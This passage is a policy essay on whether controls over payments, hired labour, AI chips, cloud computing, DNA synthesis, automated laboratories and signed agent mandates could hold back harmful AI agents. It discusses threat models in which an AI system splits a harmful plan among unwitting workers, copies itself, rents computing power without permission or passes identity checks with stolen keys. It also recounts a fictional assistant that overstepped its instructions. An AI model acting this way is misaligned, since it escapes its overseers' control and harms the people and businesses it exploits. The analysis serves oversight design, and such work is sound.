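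The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered his services to AI agents for $5 an hour. No agent approached him, so he applied for tasks himself, and after two days he had earned nothing. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. A human employer would probably have given up sooner or hired someone else.

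The marketplace could also be a chokepoint, because it can read every posting and holds the customer's money until the work is approved. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and they counted only one of these as a false alarm. The real false-alarm rate is probably higher, because they tested the rules on the same postings they had studied, and their breakdown of abusive tasks by type adds up to only 35. But even a less accurate filter would give someone a chance to refuse a task before any worker saw it. According to the paper, the site had no such screening at the time.

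### What North Korean workers got past

Companies have already spent years hiring people who lied about who they were. The US Department of Justice has prosecuted schemes in which North Korean IT workers took remote jobs under American identities to earn money for their government. In July 2025 it announced a prison sentence for Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023 and brought in over $17 million. In another case, announced the month before, workers got jobs at more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024.

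Federal agents ended Chapman's part in the scheme by searching her home. KnowBe4, a computer security training company, caught a North Korean hire on its own in July 2024. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, but security software raised an alarm when his new laptop began loading malware, and staff isolated the laptop within about half an hour. A worker who only did his job would not have triggered that alarm. The official counts therefore leave out any workers who stayed quiet and whose accomplices nobody found. The counts also don't show how long a typical worker kept a job, which may have been much less than three years.

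These cases are good evidence that interviews and payroll records do not reliably reveal a false identity in remote work. The employers' wage and tax records looked normal throughout because the stolen identities belonged to real people. An AI employer could benefit from the same weakness, since many freelancers never meet their clients and judge them mainly by whether they pay.

But in the North Korean cases, the worker deceived the employer, which had a personnel department, security software and a legal duty to check who it hired. If an AI system deceives a freelancer it hires, she has to notice the deception without any of these. She may also have less reason to check, because an employer risks its data and systems, while she mostly risks not being paid. She can, however, quit a single task more easily than a company can dismiss an employee.

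The North Koreans also had the backing of a state and help from people in the United States. Investigators could find and arrest those helpers, and an AI system that depended on human accomplices would have the same vulnerability. Agents that deal directly with many short-term workers might not need anyone who knows as much as Chapman did.

### When each worker sees less

Long before AI, employers could keep workers from knowing what their work was for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the US government was enriching uranium for the atomic bomb. Most learned the purpose only after the bombing of Hiroshima. But they had accepted secrecy as part of the war effort, and armed guards enforced it, so freelancers might ask more questions than they did.

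Two hospital experiments give a better idea of when people refuse. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a doctor telephoned 22 nurses who did not know him and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were on their way to do it when the researchers stopped them. Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug that nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were willing to give the overdose.

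The second group could recognise the danger and ask someone else about it. Splitting a plan into small tasks takes away both advantages, since each worker knows less about what the task is for and may have no colleagues to ask. However, these are old studies of a profession trained to follow doctors' orders. A freelancer has no similar duty to obey a stranger, though she may need the money.

Some people will also apply for work that looks plainly wrong. One posting on RentAHuman offered $150 for each verified account at a financial company, which Mehta and Deshkumar regard as typical recruitment of money mules. It received 35 applications, slightly more than the median of 29. We do not know how many applicants would have done the work. The researchers also cite earlier work which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk. The customers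 there were presumably human, so some workers were willing to take such jobs before AI systems began hiring.

A human organiser who divides a harmful project among 20 workers usually needs recruiters and supervisors, who see several tasks and may work out what they are for. An AI agent can do those jobs itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that by hiring people an agent gains their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects. The agent could do this without any of them knowing enough to object. I expect this loss of middle managers to matter more than whether the workers know that their employer is software.

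### More workers, more witnesses

Splitting a plan also brings in more people, any of whom might talk. Suppose that each of n workers independently has a probability r of reporting a task. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one person did all the work and understood it, she might have a 50% chance of reporting it. If 20 workers each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one reports it is 18%, so the plan is less likely to be discovered. That chance would return to 50% if each worker's were about 3.4%. More witnesses can therefore make up for a large drop in what each one knows, but only up to a point.

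However, the workers' decisions are unlikely to be independent. If an agent gives everyone the same plausible explanation, they may all believe it, so hiring a twentieth worker adds little to the chance that someone notices a problem. One person with relevant experience could matter more than many without it. For example, an electrician may recognise that a wiring job is unsafe when ten couriers would have delivered the parts without questioning the job.

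A single report may also look trivial to whoever receives it. The police can do little with a complaint about an odd delivery, and the worker may have only a username and a payment as evidence. The marketplace is better placed to act because it can see what else the same account has ordered, although connecting individually harmless steps is a separate problem. It can act only if workers can easily report a task and someone reads the reports.

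## Which chokepoints depend on what is sold rather than on how the buyer behaves?

A pharmacist asks for a prescription before selling a prescription drug. She doesn't need to know how often the customer shops or whether a person or software placed the order, so even if AI agents placed most of her orders, she would still refuse those without a prescription.

Some sellers check the buyer's licence. Others check the item, as when a DNA company compares an ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones, or the quantity, as when a seller has to report any sale above a certain amount. These checks don't need a baseline of normal behaviour, so they should be affected much less by the varied habits of AI agents than fraud scores or spending alerts are.

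More orders can overwhelm a check on what is sold if the check produces false alarms. Suppose a DNA company receives 1,000 orders a week and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A biologist who spends an hour on each false alarm has about ten hours of work a week. If customers' AI agents raise the number of orders to 10,000, she has about 100 hours, and a dangerous order is harder to find among ten times as many false alarms. A licence check avoids this problem if software can look up the licence and refuse the sale without human judgement.

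### Advanced chips

Sellers can easily check the chip itself because its computing power is part of its specification. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, restricts chips above certain performance levels. One of its measures is total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives Nvidia's H100 a TPP of 15,832. That number is the same whoever buys the chip, and few companies design chips this powerful, so BIS has few sellers to supervise.

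Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to about 45 countries. They also need one to supply companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

A chip's specification shows that it is powerful, but not what anyone will do with it. The crop-forecast company could use the same chips as someone running unsanctioned copies of a model, and legitimate demand is very large, so BIS has to look at where the buyer comes from. This may work against a rival government, but it is a poor guide to danger from an AI system, because an American company would pass even if its agent had started to pursue its own aims.

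Export controls on chips also have a gap when customers can rent computing power without receiving a chip. BIS had advised that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). From October 2023, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review.

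On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to 758 H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across them. Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days to get a licence.

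BIS now expects chip exporters to obtain records of whom a data centre serves and who owns those companies. If the data centre won't provide enough information and the exporter can't resolve the doubt before the sale, BIS presumes that the exporter knew it needed a licence. These checks still don't require a baseline of the buyer's behaviour, because they cover ownership and quantity rather than habits. But exporters who could once rely on a chip's specification now depend on how carefully someone else checks identities.

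The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. But BIS now maintains that supplying chips to foreign data centres in order to serve Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

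The government is also collecting more records of quantities. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these reports, including the product, its TPP, the quantity, the companies involved and any additional end users. Officials could use the reports to notice a company accumulating chips through many small purchases, even if no single order looked unusual.

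Some reformers also want to check where chips are after the sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes location checks in a proposed system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. Tracking could reveal that a chip was smuggled across a border, but it would reveal little about renting, because a rented chip stays where its licence allows.

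Enforcement has been slow. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to the company, and President Trump suggested that the delay may have been meant to protect relations with China. AI agents did not cause this delay. A licence check works only if officials investigate buyers and are willing to refuse them, and integrating AI into the economy does not change whether they do so.

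The economic integration of AI does add to exporters' work. As more businesses run agents, more data centres will want advanced chips, and each will have more customers. Exporters will then have longer customer lists to examine, though they won't have to decide whether anyone on them is behaving normally.

### Customers who rent computing power

Years before the November rule, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify their largest customers, much as banks do. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt most customers, and adjust it as technology changed. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers above the threshold. The government would need staff who could design and enforce the scheme with the industry,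 and it would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. They acknowledged that the scheme would not address every risk from AI.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) writes that Heim and other researchers later proposed a wider role for cloud companies as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A cloud company could, for instance, check the size of a training run that a customer had reported to a regulator, and cut off a customer who broke the rules.

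American law now contains part of the 2023 proposal. Under the November rule, exporters collect customer records from foreign data centres, but to find owners in restricted countries rather than dangerous projects. An earlier executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the government has revoked it. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The resulting duties fall on the developer rather than the cloud company.

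An agent's erratic habits hardly affect whether it reaches a threshold this high. For example, the crop-forecast agent might rent sixty servers, each with eight H100s, for an hour to test a new model.

1. A TPP of 15,832 at 16 bits corresponds to about 990 trillion operations a second.
2. The 480 chips could therefore do at most 1.7 × 10²¹ operations in an hour.
3. That is about one six-thousandth of the European threshold.

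The company could run this job every night for 16 years before the total reached the 10²⁵ threshold. A spending alert might go off on the first night, while a regulator using the threshold would have no reason to contact the company. But the regulator would also miss the forty servers that nobody at the company wanted. The theft at METR would not have counted toward the threshold, because the attacker used existing models instead of training a new one. Ansari compares three sets of rules, from the EU, the United States and Britain, and finds that none imposes duties based on inference, the computing used to run a trained model.

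Customer checks would be difficult to extend to inference. Training customers tend to be large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, so a cloud company could call every one of them. Inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. A provider can verify who opened an account, but that does not tell it which of the account's million requests to ask about. To find out, it would usually have to look for unusual patterns, which again requires a baseline. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes more on users' privacy than asking about a training run.

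Many of the tools for such monitoring already exist. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and 15 of them rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. But Ansari judged them ready on the assumption that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have low or medium capabilities. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating.

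Critics of computing thresholds also point out that developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed threshold will go out of date and suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly. But if the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the panel would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level within three years. More ordinary businesses would then exceed it, so the scheme would no longer cover only a short list of customers, which is what made it practical. Integration makes this worse because it gives ordinary businesses more reasons to rent large amounts of computing power.

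Developers can also get more out of a model by giving it more computing power when it runs. Ansari cites research suggesting that this might reduce the training needed for a given ability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. Some of the computing saved in training is then used for inference, which a training threshold does not cover.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more direct problem. Ansari cites an argument that they make control through cloud companies partly obsolete, since people can run them elsewhere. The argument is persuasive for someone who needs one copy of a small model and already owns a suitable computer. It is much less persuasive for Karnofsky's scenario, in which an AI system runs hundreds of millions of copies, because running that many still requires getting a very large amount of hardware.

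### Synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says that responsible providers, including his own company, compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If a match worries them, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

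A sequence check gives the same result whether a professor or an AI agent placed the order. After a match, the provider has to judge whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, since some laboratories have good reasons to study dangerous organisms. The provider can confirm that a university exists and employs the researcher, but it is much harder to confirm that the stated purpose is true. AI integration mostly weakens this judgement rather than the sequence check, because AI systems write convincing project descriptions. A provider should therefore give less weight to how plausible an explanation sounds and more to approvals it can confirm with the institution.

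The sequence check has a different weakness, which is that its lists need constant maintenance. Gammack expects comparisons with known dangers to become less reliable as AI helps scientists design sequences less like those found in nature. He thinks better screening technology is as necessary as a law requiring screening.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how the government later made it a condition of federal funding, then reversed course in mid-2025. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These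 suppliers must use screening software tested by NIST, a federal standards institute. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. A violation can make a researcher ineligible for federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The machine checks the requested DNA each time it is used, whether a person or an agent sends the job. Few people are working on putting this into practice. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work at the non-profit Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that,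 as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They are recruiting people to work on this.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals do not have to follow the policy. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and Gammack warns that they may win orders away from suppliers that screen. This helps explain why DNA companies want the government to regulate them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter to Congress signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded science, but neither has become law.

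American rules also cover only part of the market. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34%. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. That incentive is weak for a provider that sells mainly at home. The British government is considering legally requiring providers to check that customers are legitimate and to report worrying orders, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts.

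Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Even if the campaign meets both targets, some suppliers may not screen at all and others may miss orders they should have caught.

### Laboratories that take orders from software

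In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments that customers order remotely. Customers no longer need a technician, and AI agents may not need one either if the laboratory accepts their orders. A technician could see the materials and refuse the work, so the laboratory's own checks become more important as fewer people handle experiments.

Automation also changes what a DNA provider knows about its customers. If the laboratory orders the DNA, the provider may see only a laboratory with a long record of legitimate orders, and not the client or the client's agent. Chip sellers may likewise not see the companies that rent chips from a foreign data centre. A similar remedy might work for DNA. Providers could require automated laboratories to verify their clients and keep records, and could decline to supply any laboratory that refused.

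The laboratory has an advantage over a supplier who sells a single ingredient, because it receives instructions for the whole procedure. It can compare them with a project that the client's institution has approved, rather than with a baseline of normal experiments. Looking for unusual experiments would give it the same trouble that the cloud company has with its varied customers, because research is supposed to try new things.

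There seem to be no public data on how many automated laboratories accept orders from AI agents, so these effects are still predictions. Work on protecting such laboratories is also at an early stage. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues announced a programme that will begin with automated laboratories, contract research companies, and materials such as live pathogens.

The table sets these resources beside the payments and hired labour discussed earlier.

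| Resource | Number of suppliers | What sellers or workers check | Behavioural baseline needed? | Likely effect of integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Many | Identity, fixed limits and the payer's habits | Yes, for much of fraud scoring | Habits reveal less, while identity checks hold up better |
| Hired labour | Very many | Whatever the worker can see of the task and employer | No, but workers need to understand the task | Each worker may know less about the purpose |
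| Advanced chips | Few designers | Performance, destination and ownership | No | Small, apart from more customers to check |
| Computing power for large training runs | A few large and many small | Identity and quantity | No | Small at first, but larger if efficiency gains force the threshold down |
| Computing power for running models | A few large and many small, plus users' own machines | Account identity and patterns of use | Yes, to find misuse within an account | Large, because legitimate requests become numerous and varied |
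| Synthetic DNA | Many, about a third of them in China | The sequence, then the customer's legitimacy | No, but flagged orders need judgement | More false alarms, and stated purposes count for less |
| Automated laboratories | Probably few | The client, the project and the procedure | No, if the laboratory has a list of approved projects | Fewer people who could refuse the work |

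## Can verified identity and explicit permission replace the baseline?

Several companies and researchers want sellers and other gatekeepers to check who authorised an AI agent's purchase and whether it is within the limits that person set, rather than whether the request is unusual. The result of this check does not depend on what other customers do. If a company has allowed its agent to spend $50,000, software can refuse any spending above that whether agents place 1% of all orders or 90%, and it can check 100,000 orders as reliably as 1,000.

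A mandate, the record of what a principal has authorised, would also give sellers some of the principal's own knowledge of its needs, which they cannot find in past orders. Its usefulness depends, as with any fixed reference, on how well its limits were chosen.

### One purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows how this could work. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what each party has to check, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes purchases with and without a person present. Suppose the crop-forecast company wants its agent to buy ten weather sensors once the price falls below $400 each.

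**The principal signs.** The agent drafts a mandate to buy ten sensors of a named model from either of two suppliers for at most $4,000. A manager reads the draft on a screen that must not run on a language model, and approves it with her fingerprint. Software then adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The mandate also includes the agent's own public key, so that other agents cannot use it. The signature proves that someone with access to the manager's key approved these limits for this agent, but not that she read them or that the company let her spend the money. AP2 also allows a trusted agent company to sign for the user, and sellers then rely on that company's word that the user agreed.

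**The agent receives a credential.** A few days later the agent finds the sensors at $390. The supplier sends a signed offer, and the agent signs its acceptance. The agent passes the payment part to a credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, which checks the signatures and spending limits and issues a token for this purchase. The token proves that the holder of the agent's key approved the purchase and that the price is within the limits. It does not prove that the agent is still serving the company, because an agent that has followed an instruction planted on a web page still has the same key.

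**The supplier verifies the order.** It compares the accepted offer with the one it made, and checks that the mandate covers these goods and this supplier. It can then be fairly confident that the company permitted the order, but it doesn't learn what the sensors are for. To protect customers' privacy, AP2 shows each party only the limits it needs to check. A supplier with doubts can refuse to continue until a person confirms the purchase, which restores one of the human decisions that automation removed.

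**The payment provider applies the limits.** For a single purchase, the software only has to compare two numbers. For a budget covering repeated purchases, someone has to keep a running total. AP2 forbids an agent to offer a one-off mandate to a second seller unless the first has rejected it. But it treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider would keep its own count rather than rely on the agent.

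**The parties keep a record.** The supplier and the payment processor each return a signed receipt. In a dispute, an investigator can match the receipts to the mandates to establish what each party agreed to. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents may be able to erase or falsify records of their own behaviour. Signatures make falsified records easy to detect but do not prevent deletion, and AP2 does not specify how long the parties must keep their records. The receipts also do not show what the company did with the sensors.

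**The principal withdraws permission.** AP2's core specification has no procedure for cancelling a mandate early. It recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. In the documentation's sample purchase of a pair of shoes, the mandate lasts one hour. The company could also ask its bank to block the card, but neither measure reverses a purchase after the sensors have arrived.

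These checks are strongest when different companies carry them out. AP2 lets one company supply the agent, the approval screen and the payment credential, and a break-in at that company could then defeat several checks at once.

### Adoption by late 2026

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal (Nicastro, *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2*). In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, whose working groups are still developing it. Lumar (2026), which audits websites, still rated adoption as "early pilots" in late July and knew of no verified deployment by an outside company. Shops can use AP2 without publishing anything that Lumar's software could detect, so Lumar may have missed some deployments. Even so, the number of partners is weak evidence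 of how many purchases use the protocol.

The card networks have their own programmes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens to use in place of card numbers. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests to a shop's website. The shop can look up the agent's key in a directory to distinguish an approved shopping agent from other automated visitors. Many banks and retailers are still at the pilot stage.

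Other companies, including the payments startup Skyfire and Trulioo, which already verified people and businesses, sell "know your agent" checks that establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. A seller who buys these checks has to trust them, and there seem to be no independent figures on how often the companies vouch for the wrong agent.

In the United States, the standards institute NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify their agents and control what they may do. The paper was a request for comments on a possible demonstration project and did not set a standard. Most purchases by agents in late 2026 therefore probably reach sellers without a mandate the seller can verify.

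### What governments could require

Private schemes cover only the companies that join them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that a running copy of an AI system could carry an identifier linked to information about it, such as its past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) described the shared systems that would make identifiers useful for much more than finding someone to blame. These systems would connect an agent's actions to a person or company, govern how agents deal with others, and help people detect and reverse harmful actions.

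Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that enters a contract to be registered to a person or organisation legally accountable for all its actions. They point out that courts rarely hold people liable for outcomes they could neither foresee nor control. A principal is also normally bound only by acts within the authority it gave or appeared to give, and a very broad instruction leaves the limits of that authority unclear. They also discuss licences for agents in areas such as finance or critical infrastructure, and rules confining some agents to approved platforms where someone can monitor them.

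A licence could also come with a spending limit. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes testing agents on three aspects of reliability and letting each agent's worst result determine how much it may put at risk. Results lose value with age, so a score R counts as R × e^(−λt) after time t, where λ sets the rate of decline. If scores halve in a year, an agent that scored 0.8 falls below a threshold of 0.6 after about five months and has to take the tests again. Baxi proves that no agent can put more at risk than its limit allows, but this follows almost directly from assuming that the system enforces the limit. It is less clear that the tests predict how an agent will behave in business, because Ling and colleagues found sudden violations when targets rose.

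*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most far-reaching proposal. It would create a legal entity called an "A-corp", which people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. An agent would need a digital certificate to act for an A-corp, and could give other agents narrower, revocable permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A bank could use a public registry to confirm an agent's identity and limits in a fraction of a second.

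Arbel and colleagues want to use A-corps to find the person behind an action. They also want to use them to decide which collection of copies and helpers counts as a single agent, so that a court can impose a penalty that affects its behaviour. No market of A-corps exists yet, but they expect AI systems to guard an A-corp's assets, because a system needs money and computing power whatever its goals are. A system would therefore share control only with systems that have similar goals, and A-corps that shared it with the wrong systems would lose their money and disappear.

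The proposal could also remove an obstacle by giving an AI system a lawful way, through an A-corp, to acquire the legal identity and money it now lacks. Arbel and colleagues reply that a system with harmful aims would seek resources anyway, by less visible means, and that courts could confiscate an A-corp's assets. But confiscation usually comes after the harm. Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, with exceptions such as fraud or an A-corp set up with too little money. An owner who had invested $20,000 would therefore have a weak financial incentive to prevent millions of dollars of damage.

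### Authorised purchases can still be dangerous

A person who plans to misuse an AI system can sign a valid mandate. The seller will correctly verify his identity and his approval of the purchase, and the plan will still go ahead. An agent serving an honest principal can also do harm within its permitted limits if it misunderstands the task or follows someone else's instructions.

Hard caps are the best reply to this objection. They limit what an agent can obtain, and nobody has to judge the agent's purpose. Sellers of the most dangerous goods can still check the item itself. A cap gives more protection when the harm grows with the money spent.

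Suppose the crop-forecast company lets its agent spend up to $50,000 a month on cloud services from three named providers. The agent normally spends $30,000. Each server has eight H100 chips, which rent for $2.50 an hour each.

| What happens | What the monthly limit does |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to buy laboratory equipment | Stops it, because the seller is not on the list |
| The agent orders $80,000 of computing at once | Stops it |
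| A thief spends $28,600 a day, as METR's did | Bounds it, since the spare $20,000 lasts about 17 hours |
| Forty servers run an unwanted job for ten hours | Misses it, because the job costs only $8,000 |
| The agent uses a login it found online | Misses it, because the company pays nothing |

The limit would greatly reduce the loss from a theft like METR's, which reached about $600,000. Here the thief could take $20,000 before the month's budget ran out. Another $50,000 would become available the next month, for a total of $70,000, but the company would probably notice before then because its own forecasts would stop too. An exhausted budget can therefore alert the company without a baseline, but losing forecasts just before planting would be expensive. Companies will therefore be tempted to set their limits well above what they expect to need, which leaves more for a thief.

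These figures assume someone counts the money as the agent spends it. If the count depends on billing data that arrive a day late, the thief gets another $28,600. The limit must also block spending, which the one in the Codex case did not do. If the company has ten agents with separate limits of $50,000 each, its total exposure is $500,000 unless it also sets a combined limit.

Adding a daily limit of $2,500 would stop the unwanted job on the forty servers in less than two hours on a day when the agent had already spent its usual $1,000. The agent could still run its hour-long test on sixty machines, which costs $1,200. The company would have to raise the limit in busy seasons and remember to lower it afterward.

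Misuse that stays within the limit could continue indefinitely. The spare $20,000 a month pays for about eleven H100s running day and night. That is far too few to run the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's scenario, but it may be enough to keep a few copies of a model running without permission. The monthly limit also wouldn't stop a dangerous purchase that costs $40.

### Permitted steps that add up

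*How to Count AIs* opens with a fictional story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents from other companies. Some of these agents survey nearby networks, while others propose new settings. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his home has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The assistants all insist that they kept to his instructions, and some of the AI agents involved no longer exist.

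Each agent did a small part of a job that its principal had approved, and none had to know that the result was a crime. Purchases can combine in the same way. If five suppliers each sell the same customer 40 units of a material, and each would question an order of 100, only someone who can see all five orders will know that the customer has 200.

AP2's privacy rules make such sums harder. The supplier receives the part of the mandate that lists the goods, while the credential provider and card network receive the part about the payment. A supplier therefore knows what it sold but not what the customer bought elsewhere. The credential provider may see payments to all five suppliers without knowing what they were for. According to AP2, an automatic way to match a payment to its goods record would be useful, but the current version doesn't include one.

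Defenders could answer the objection by keeping totals across sellers. If every agent had to present an identifier linked to its principal, as Arbel and colleagues propose, a regulator could require sellers of certain goods to report the quantities sold under that identifier. For one controlled material, this requires a threshold but no baseline. It would reveal the 200 units even if five agents had bought them, provided all five were registered to the same principal.

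Totals are much less useful when the steps are of different kinds. A server, a delivery and a piece of laboratory equipment do not add up to a number to compare with a threshold. Someone would instead have to search for suspicious combinations among millions of customers, most of whom have ordinary reasons for buying the same things. That would bring back the false alarms that mandates were supposed to avoid, and it would require a detailed record of what everyone buys. A principal's own staff can more easily understand how the steps fit together, if they are honest and someone has kept a record of the whole job.

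### Permission that nobody read

The man in the story tapped "Yes" and declined to look at the technical details. Many principals will probably do the same, especially since the agent writes the first draft of the mandate. Even an agent with no harmful purpose may ask for broad limits to avoid interruptions. The signature won't show how long the principal spent reviewing the draft.

Mandates could still reduce how much people have to read. A manager won't carefully read every order a busy agent places, but she might read twelve monthly mandates. The risk is that each mandate gives the agent authority for a whole month.

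Short expiry limits that risk, because a careless approval soon lapses, but it also requires more approvals. If the company used a separate one-hour mandate for each rental, the manager would be back to more than 1,800 requests a year, compared with 52 for weekly mandates, and would probably approve them out of habit. The best expiry therefore depends on how long the task takes and how much attention she has.

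Companies could set narrow limits for routine orders and require a person to approve the exact goods and price for anything new or large, so that the approver can focus on the purchases that matter. AP2 supports both kinds of purchase. But someone still has to decide which purchases are routine, and a dangerous order may be neither new nor large.

### Unregistered and falsely identified agents

The agents that defenders worry about most may not register. The obvious response is to refuse unregistered agents, even if that means declining some legitimate agents' purchases. Arbel and colleagues think that an AI system that escaped its developer's control would then be "effectively unbanked". It might copy itself onto another computer, but it would struggle to buy the computing power to keep running, because a provider would prefer a customer it could sue.

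Arbel and colleagues do not expect sellers to refuse unidentified agents voluntarily. Some sellers profit from anonymous trade, and many others would rather not check, because checking costs money and a seller who didn't know is harder to blame. They therefore want the law to require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm an agent caused. A lighter alternative they suggest would apply the rule only in high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. That list could reasonably include large sales of computing power.

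A legal duty would also have to cover enough sellers, because an unregistered agent needs only one cloud provider that will accept it and can buy across borders in seconds. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognise each other's registries but expect this to be slow.

False identities are a problem even for sellers who check their customers' identities. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without permission, including obtaining resources, one of its four areas. The models of the time could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when the institute used only the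 hardest versions.

Those results suggest that identity checks were an obstacle in early 2025, but the results are now mostly of historical interest. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The 60% figure covers all the skills tested, so it does not show how often models now get through identity checks. The tests also took place in simplified environments, where no fraud team was looking for the models.

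An AI system could obtain a verified identity by stealing a registered agent's key or persuading a person to register it. The North Korean workers passed employers' checks by using the names of real Americans, and a registry of agents would be no more reliable than the checks on their owners. The registry would still give investigators a person to question, and the owner of a stolen key could revoke it once she noticed the theft.

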